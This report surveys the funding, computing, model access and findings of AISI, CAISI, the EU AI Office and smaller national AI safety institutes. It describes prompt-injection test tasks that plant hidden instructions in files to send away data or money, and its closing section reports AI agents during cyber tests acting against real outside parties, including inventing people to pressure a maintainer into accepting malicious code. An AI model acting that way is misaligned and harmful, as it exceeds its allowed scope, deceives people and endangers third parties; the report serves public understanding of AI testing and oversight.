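To run a finished model, a group of chips holds its weights (the numbers learned in training) in memory and calculates each answer a few letters at a time. A dozen or so chips may be enough for one copy of a large model. Training the same model means passing trillions of words through it and adjusting the weights, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Safety bodies don't train frontier models, so they can manage with far fewer chips. They may want to modify a model, for instance by retraining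 it on a few hundred examples to see whether it stops refusing requests, but this also takes relatively few chips.

When a government tests a closed model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, its staff usually send prompts over a network, and the model runs in a data centre that the company owns or rents. A public supercomputer can't take over this work without a copy of the model. It is useful for testing open-weight models and for a safety body's own research, but a share in one adds less to pre-deployment testing than its size suggests.

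### AISI and the British supercomputers

The AI Security Institute advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource, a national pool of AI supercomputers, and in a programme to build a larger machine. Some of that sum is probably for computers that haven't been built. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, Britain plans to have a £750 million national supercomputer in 2030.

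The most powerful machine in the pool today is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,448 Nvidia chips. AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave Parliament that figure in April 2026 and said Dawn in Cambridge had another 1,024 Intel chips (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a different Cambridge machine, Zenith.

Nobody seems to have published AISI's share of these machines. Workshop slides from STFC (2024), a British research council, list the institute next to the national allocation schemes and the shares of two local partners, but give no percentages. In early 2024, O'Malley reported in *Take back CTRL* that the institute would also help approve projects and could examine the code they ran, though officials had not yet settled the details.

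More than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI in January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, so an equal split would give each about 16 chips. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can each receive up to a million chip-hours (University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*), equivalent to using the whole machine for more than a week. AISI presumably gets much more than an equal split because it has priority. It at least has enough to share, since Geodesic Research, a philanthropically funded group, thanked AISI for access to Isambard-AI in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a paper on training models.

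Even all of Isambard-AI would be too small to train a frontier model. It draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. But AISI probably has plenty of computing power for running open-weight models and studying how they work. It promises researchers "ample compute" on its recruitment page.

### CAISI and the AI Office

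CAISI doesn't seem to have published anything about its own computers. It must own or rent some, because it downloaded and tested DeepSeek's open-weight model in April 2026. The Department of Energy is an obvious source of more computing power, since its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving the center to another department, and listed Energy's security expertise and its supercomputing agreement with AI companies among the advantages of a move there.

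CAISI is already supposed to coordinate with the Energy Department, but there is no public sign that it can use the computers at the department's laboratories. In August 2026 NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI and those computers (NIST, 2026). It joined through its centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, not through CAISI.

CAISI also needs computers for classified work. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST. Testers can't send classified questions about nerve agents to an ordinary commercial data centre, so someone has to install a copy of the model on an approved network.

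The AI Office's computing power and testing contracts are equally obscure. The EU part-owns several large supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, and the office could presumably arrange to use them for open-weight models. For closed models it will depend on the provider's computers, as AISI and CAISI do, so its legal power to demand access matters more than the EU's supercomputers.

### What a test costs

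The three bodies don't seem to publish what their tests cost in computing power. As a hypothetical example, if one demanding test of a frontier model, with many long attempts at hard tasks, used $200,000 of computing power, it would cost slightly more than CAISI can pay a researcher for a year.

A $200,000 test would cost 2 percent of CAISI's $10 million appropriation, or 1.3 percent of the $15 million that includes this year's share of its loan. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and CAISI signed its first agreements in 2024, so it completes roughly 20 a year. At $200,000 each, 20 tests would cost $4 million a year, or 40 percent of the appropriation. If each model needed separate tests of that size for hacking, biology and chemistry, the total would be $12 million, more than the whole appropriation.

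CAISI's actual bill is probably much lower. Most of its 40 evaluations involved older models, and a chemistry quiz takes far less computing than hours of attempts to break into a network. Developers may also let the center use unreleased models for free, although neither side seems to have said who pays. A $200,000 test would take about 0.25 percent of AISI's planned £60 million for the year.

Repeating a test is expensive but necessary for a reliable estimate. Suppose a model breaks into a mock company network in 3 attempts out of 10. The standard error, the typical amount by which such an estimate is off by chance, is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10), or about 14 percentage points, so the true success rate could easily be 15 or 45 percent. Forty attempts would halve the error to about 7 points. If each attempt cost $3,000, the 30 extra attempts would add $90,000 for a single task.

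The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a free tool, optstop, to reduce this cost. According to AISI, the tool repeats a test while the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. For example, if a model fails every time, there is little reason to pay for a thousand runs.

### From the public interface to the weights

Testers who have paid for the computing can still reach very different conclusions depending on what the developer lets them see.

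Testers using the **public interface** have the same chat window or paid connection as any customer, so they learn what an ordinary user can make the model do. When the model refuses, they can't tell whether it could have answered, so their results show only the minimum it can do. Unlike special access, an ordinary account lets testers check that the public is getting the same model the developer submitted. Some models have no public interface. Only selected American organisations can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

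Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what it could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards or stolen the model. Testing the normal version as well shows how much protection the safeguards add. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. eWeek reported that Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received non-public configurations, models at several stages of development and early data on its safeguards. The researchers then looked for ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response.

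Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help testers distinguish a model that couldn't do a task from one that decided not to, or one that noticed it was being tested. It isn't conclusive, because what a model writes may not be what determined its answer. In a recruitment advertisement, the AI Security Institute describes its access to reasoning from several developers as "unique". Recruitment advertisements can exaggerate, but companies don't normally show their models' private reasoning to competitors, so only an outsider is likely to be able to compare reasoning from different developers.

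Internal documents include descriptions of the training data, the company's own test results and its security plans. Testers can use them to find out whether the test questions were in the training data, which would inflate the scores, or whether the company had found a problem and not disclosed it. AISI says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. The AI Office has the legal power to demand documents.

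Testers who have the **weights** can study the model's internal calculations, for example by training a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in them. They can also retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities reappear, and they can work without the developer watching. AISI's Model Transparency team does this kind of research on open-weight models.

No developer of a closed frontier model seems to have given its weights to any of the three bodies. The developers' caution is reasonable, because a thief could use a stolen copy forever and government laboratories make mistakes too. AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described new security measures and the work that remained. But the developers had more serious security failures that summer, so their caution doesn't prove that the weights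 are safer with them.

| Access | What testers can conclude | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary customers can make the model do | Anyone, unless the developer restricts the release |
| Safeguards reduced or off | What the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards | CAISI frequently; AISI probably for some models |
| Full reasoning | Why the model succeeded or failed, and whether it noticed the test | AISI, from several developers |
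| Internal documents | Whether the company's account of its model and safety work is accurate | AISI, in part and by consent; the AI Office, by legal request |
| Weights | How the model works inside, and which abilities retraining brings out | Anyone, for open-weight models; apparently no government body, for closed ones |

### Voluntary agreements and the 30-day limit

CAISI has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, both dating from 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among them, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

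The full agreements don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many days the testers get, what a company must do if the testers find something dangerous, or how easily either side can leave.

Later in May 2026, the Commerce Department deleted its web page about the three newest agreements, though NIST's text survives on a commercial press-release service. CAISI kept testing frontier models, so the removal probably didn't end the agreements. It may have been related to a dispute inside the administration. According to Tom's Hardware, the press had reported the day before the announcement that the White House was considering mandatory reviews of new models. Officials may not have wanted to advertise a voluntary scheme while they argued about whether to make reviews mandatory.

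In June Trump settled on a voluntary approach, signing Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had specified 90 days. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the testing framework by early August.

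Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, and a secret test determines which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess the tests, since the centers don't depend on developers' money. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time, which the testers have little of.

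More computers would save only some of that time. Testers can run hundreds of attempts at once, but specialists still have to read the results and write new tasks when a model does something unexpected. A body with a good stock of tests could finish its planned work in 30 days. But if the model behaved unexpectedly in the fourth week, testers would have almost no time to investigate, and the developer would have even less time to fix the problem.

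AISI doesn't publish a standard testing period either.

### How AISI lost access and regained it

AISI's consent-based access to models worked well until September 2026. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by mid-June (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI later wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

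On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, AISI had also had to wait for earlier models, without the public knowing.

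The administration reversed the request within three weeks. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), and the next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name them all, so it is unclear whether AISI now has Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country that relied on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

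Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, is more pessimistic. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than the next two years "unserious", The Next Web reported. The reversal came after he wrote this and somewhat weakens his argument. It also shows how much the arrangement depends on individuals. Narayan lobbied for the change, and he said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

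The EU had similar trouble earlier in the year. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but American export controls blocked the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office, began testing Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1. The AI Office has since gained its power to demand access, but it can't lift an American export ban. If Washington imposed another, a developer might have to break either EU or American law.

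### Credits from the companies under test

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, twice its public funding, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Up to two-thirds of the lab's support could therefore come from these companies. At $1.34 to the pound, £200 million would pay for about 1,300 tests costing $200,000 each.

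Credits are less useful than cash because the lab can spend them only on the donors' models. The donors also set the prices, so they determine how much work £200 million will buy. Researchers will probably build their software and habits around these models. When the credits run out, the government will have to pay the normal price or start again with another supplier.

The gift goes to the lab, not to AISI, which tests the donors' models. But the same ministers are responsible for both, and a minister who might lose £200 million of free computing has a reason to avoid a dispute with the donors over an unfavourable test. There is no evidence that this has happened. The government could reduce the risk by publishing the gift's terms, fixing its length and giving the donors no say in the lab's research.

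Independent researchers face the same problem on a smaller scale. Geodesic Research used AISI's supercomputer time for its paper, and credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to create data and grade results.

Refusing all such help would also have a drawback, because public money would then go to the companies being tested. ABC News contrasts AI testing with American crash tests, for which car-safety officials can buy a car from a dealer, wreck it and publish what they find. Testers can't buy a copy of a closed AI model, so without free access they have to pay its maker for each question. AISI's extra £120 million could pay for many questions, but not for access to a model that the developer or the US government decides to withhold.

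## Smaller national bodies and the sharing of work between countries

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia also have AI safety institutes, and China has a rough counterpart. None of them appears to have anything like AISI's £60 million a year. Their staff mostly write guidance, study test methods and represent their countries abroad. Some of the institutes are existing teams that were renamed. Fewer governments can therefore test a frontier model than the number of institutes suggests.

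### Institutes with new money or staff

Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which opened that November and has the same initials, CAISI, as the American center. That is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is about 70 percent of the American center's appropriation and less than a tenth of AISI's planned budget. Some of the money goes to outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which leaves less for permanent staff.

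Australia still had no AI safety institute in February 2025, when it took part in an international test with researchers from Data61, a unit of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The government announced an Australian AI Safety Institute that November, with A$29.9 million (about US$20 million) to set it up. By July 2026 the institute was contributing to international guidance under its own name.

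Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, in February 2024. The institute began by publishing guides to evaluation and red teaming. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, and the government wanted to expand it to around 200, about as many as AISI has. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with it in October 2025, so the institute may do more testing.

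South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it has a basis in statute. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, and a minister could not abolish that provision simply by announcing it.

### New names for existing institutions

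France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, in early 2025 without creating a new legal body. INESIA coordinates the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. These institutions already have expertise and staff, so France avoided years of recruitment. But each has its own work and budget, so INESIA's priorities have to compete with that work for funding.

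In 2024, Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. The centre opened in 2022 with S$50 million, but that money also covers work on other subjects, so it is not the institute's budget. Singapore nevertheless does a large share of the international testing.

India's government announced its institute in January 2025 as a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which universities and other research bodies do most of the work. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that the cabinet approved in 2024 with a budget of more than ₹103 billion. About 0.2 percent of this, or ₹205 million (a little over US$2 million), was for "safe and trusted AI" over five years, though the universities also have money of their own.

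China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris in February 2025. It brings together universities, state research institutes and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These members do technical research, and the association seems to exist mainly to represent them abroad. It has no regulatory power. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a separate and much more powerful body, decides which chatbots companies may offer to the public.

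| Body | New or existing staff | Money | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | New team in an existing agency | Unclear | About 30 (late 2025); goal of about 200 | Guidance; joint tests |
| South Korea | New team in a state laboratory | Unclear | About 30 planned at launch | Research; joint tests |
| Singapore | Existing university centre | S$50m for the whole centre (2022) | Unclear | Test methods; runs joint tests |
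| Canada | New institute; outside researchers do part of the work | C$50m over five years (2024) | Unclear | Research; guidance; joint tests |
| Australia | New institute | A$29.9m to set it up (2025) | Unclear | Guidance; joint tests |
| France | Four existing institutions | Their own budgets | Their own staff | Coordination; guidance; joint tests |
| India | Existing universities and research bodies | About ₹205m over five years for the wider programme (2024) | Unclear | Research |
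| China | Existing universities, institutes and laboratories | Unclear | Unclear | Representation abroad; members do the research |

Most of the figures date from launch and may have changed since. None of the eight bodies seems to routinely test closed frontier models before release. They can all test open-weight models, and anyone can buy access to most closed models after release.

### The international network

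Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India and China are not members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK and US institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their names.

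The new name describes what the network does. Its members compare methods and try to agree on good ones, but it has no inspectors and cannot order a test. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside organisations that test models. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice, which is to decide what the evaluation is for before choosing a test, record the settings and scoring rules, try to get the model's best performance, and keep logs so that others can find mistakes.

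Small differences in testing methods can make two results impossible to compare. Suppose the Canadian institute gives a model one attempt at each task and the Japanese institute gives it five and counts the best. A model that succeeds on any one attempt 20 percent of the time would score 20 percent in Canada and about 67 percent in Japan. Ministers in the two countries could then disagree about how dangerous the model is only because the institutes scored it differently.

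The United States remains a member. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 NIST promised that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NIST also noted that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Small countries therefore have some say in the methods, but the largest members do much of the drafting.

### Three joint tests

American, British and Singaporean evaluators led the first joint test in November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls it a "proof-of-concept". It covered a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which the evaluators could test without anyone's permission because it is open-weight. Small differences in how the teams set up the model and the test affected the scores, which helps explain why the network has since spent so much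 effort on procedure.

The second test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it. The United States, which had helped lead the first test three months earlier, did not take part in this test or the next.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and most ambitious test, whose results the network first published in July 2025. The participants tested AI agents in two parts, with Singapore leading the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain leading the one on cybersecurity.

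For the first part, the teams assembled 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, mostly from public collections. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as retrieve another person's chat history. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. A third group, used only for leaks, consisted of innocent requests that a careless agent could mishandle, for instance by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

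The teams prepared the tasks in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, and gave them to two unnamed models, one large and closed, the other smaller and open-weight. If every task ran in every language, there were more than 2,800 attempts. The agents used simulated tools, so fraudulent payments moved no real money. Two other models marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and people also marked the attempts. The teams calculated the pass rate from the human marks and counted how often the automatic marks differed from them.

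Most of the lessons were about testing, and Seah and colleagues said the models' scores were secondary. There were too few public tests for agents, so the teams had to rewrite questions meant for chatbots, turning "how can I do this" into "do this for me". They also had to decide how much of a tool's code to translate, and followed programmers' habits in each language. In the cybersecurity part, the participants studied the effects of different prompts and of bugs in their own test machines.

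The pass rate in the carelessness tasks was a flawed measure of safety, because an agent failed if it leaked data, refused an innocent request or couldn't use the tools. A clumsy but harmless model could therefore score worse than a skilled one that occasionally leaked a password. Telling these cases apart requires the full set of failure types.

The joint work did show how sharing can save effort. No single institute is likely to employ fluent readers of all nine languages, but together the participants could check the translations and the marking. Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. The AI Office also gained practice as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

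### The memorandum between Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States have a closer arrangement than the network. In April 2024 Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding for their two institutes to share research, run joint tests and exchange staff. Unlike a treaty, it is a non-binding statement of intent. It worked well at first. Late that year the institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, which is much closer to oversight than anything the network has done.

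In July 2026 Transformer wrote that the two bodies "technically" still had the memorandum. Two months later the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, and the memorandum gave Britain no right to object. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. That aim is legitimate, because a model that is good at hacking endangers anyone who hasn't yet fixed their software. But the request did not come from CAISI, Britain's partner in the memorandum.

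AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is only partly reassuring for a government that depends on AISI's findings, because AISI can't share results from tests it wasn't allowed to run.

### Does sharing close the gap?

Sharing works best for methods. Once Britain has published a test and Singapore has checked it in another language, Kenya can use both and pay only for computing time. Instead of running the same test on the same open-weight model ten times, the network's members can spend the money on ten different tests. The savings matter a great deal to Canada's safety body, which has about US$7 million a year, but hardly at all to a developer.

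Developers choose which governments may examine an unreleased model, and they have little reason to invite many. Each additional government means more accounts to protect and a greater chance of leaks or complaints. A developer can also refuse to let AISI pass on what it learns. A small state may therefore hear that a model is acceptable without being able to see the evidence or repeat the test.

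The institutes recognise part of this problem. In an article that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold the details of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tests because they could help an attacker. This exception is sensible, but it means that outsiders will know least about the most dangerous abilities unless governments share the details confidentially.

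INESIA recommends that evaluators with limited resources start from the decision their results will inform, and run light tests before expensive ones. This is good advice for a small state, which usually can't make a foreign company change its model but can decide whether its own tax office should use it and warn its banks about a new kind of attack. Many of these tests need only an ordinary paid account, and a national institute is more likely than AISI to notice that a model is easily fooled in a language such as Telugu.

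Small countries often, and reasonably, accept foreign safety assessments of aircraft and medicines. But the regulators that make those assessments can normally require manufacturers by law to provide evidence. AISI and CAISI have only the evidence that developers agree to give them, so a country that relies on their work also depends on the companies' consent.

### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

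On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to carry out mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds.

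The first list had 22 names. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) counted them as 22 countries, but two are Finnish leaders and one is the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries. Five of the network's ten members appear: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. The other five (Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States) do not, and neither does China. Støre and Stubb had deliberately left out any call to slow or pause AI development. Such a call might have put off more governments.

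The appeal does not itself create an agency or an agreed threshold, as Hindustan Times pointed out in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and governments would have to negotiate both. Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. But he has left the form open because some governments distrust the UN.

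The comparison with the IAEA is useful up to a point. The agency lets countries without nuclear scientists benefit from inspections they could not carry out themselves, and small states lack an equivalent for AI. But its inspectors can count and weigh uranium, whereas an AI model is a file that someone can copy in secret. AI inspectors would have to monitor large data centres or get access to the models themselves. The IAEA also began as an American proposal, which President Eisenhower put to the UN in 1953, and the present American government does not want a similar body for AI.

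### The American refusal

Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme of control. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He accepted international dialogue but argued that each country should make its own laws. He wasn't simply reacting to Stubb and Støre, since he had used almost the same words in February, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

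Kratsios's argument has some merit, since a global regulator would answer to no electorate and might be slow. However, it doesn't help countries without AI developers of their own. Kenya's parliament can pass AI laws, but it can't inspect a model in California. China, the other main producer of AI models, does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). Other governments could set up a body without Washington, but it would have no reliable access to most of the best closed models.

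President Emmanuel Macron of France, who had not signed the Nordic appeal, tried a less formal approach. On 9 November he brought together governments, researchers and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Treasury Secretary also took part. The meeting produced the Paris Call for the safety of AI. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), participants agreed to build on the network's work to create a common evaluation framework, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format on a single public repository. Developers promised to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models.

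The repository could save small institutes a lot of duplicated work. The developers' promise could matter even more, if institutes like those of Canada or Kenya came to count as "qualified" and got access before release. But the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. It is also unclear whether the US government endorsed the text.

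## What the bodies have found with the means they have

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. AISI published about 40 blog posts between January and late October, going by the list on its website (AISI, 2026). The two numbers aren't comparable, because some of AISI's posts only announce partnerships, and CAISI has published few of its results. Both measure activity. Findings are what the work newly reveals, such as a weakness in a model's safeguards, and effects are what developers or governments do in response. Even a poorly funded body can be busy, so findings and effects are better evidence of whether its money and staff are adequate.

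### AISI's simulated break-ins

AISI's best-documented work in 2026 concerns hacking. It builds cyber ranges, which are mock company networks that an AI agent tries to take over by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps over 10 attempts, against 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which finished the range twice as often. That increase alone is weak evidence of progress, because two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of comparisons this small. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had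 failed to finish (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026)). Test results can therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the model keeps its name.

| Published in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
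| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders, the agents could set off alarms without penalty, and AISI gave the agents initial access to the network. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say how it would do against better-defended ones.

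With help from the American firm SpecterOps, AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a mock research company with much stronger security. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Two OpenAI models solved it every time they completed a run.

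GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this range is very probably above 75 percent. It is less clear how far that carries over to real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no human team was defending the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that AISI had disabled some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any passwords. AISI still considers the results a lower bound, because a larger budget or a human helper could improve them. It plans to repeat the test with models starting outside the network.

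Running the models was cheap. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so all 23 successful runs together probably cost less than $10,000. For this kind of test, a safety body mainly needs people who can build a convincing target, and they may have to build a harder one every few months.

### How fast the models improve

AISI also estimates how quickly models are getting better at hacking. It works out how long a cyber expert would need for each of its tasks, then finds the length of the longest tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

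The revised figure is close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from METR's results on software tasks, which is some evidence that it doesn't just reflect AISI's choice of questions. But AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so it couldn't tell how much longer the tasks could get before the models failed.

In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. By July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for two recent Chinese models. One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as a closed model released five months earlier. The gap is roughly how long governments have to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. AISI warned that the result might not hold after the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

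### The July runs: could AISI contain its own tests?

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

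Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. Neither rate is a reliable guide to how the models behave elsewhere, partly because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

AISI handled the incident well once it knew. It stopped every run within an hour of discovery, told the software platform GitHub, and published its account a week later. The agents hadn't broken out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separates them from AISI's other computers. But the behaviour had started three days before anyone noticed. AISI had no system for watching the runs live, and found out only when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network.

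AISI also admitted errors in the design. It hadn't reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as the models improved, and a faulty prompt in some runs led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. OpenAI points out in its own account that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. An experiment AISI published in April might have made it more cautious, since an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member.

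Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed similar incidents on the same day as AISI. Anthropic had found four in tests built by an outside partner, where the models had been told they had no internet connection but a mistake gave them one. AISI was thus no worse than the companies at containing its tests, though that is a low standard for a public body that runs practice attacks.

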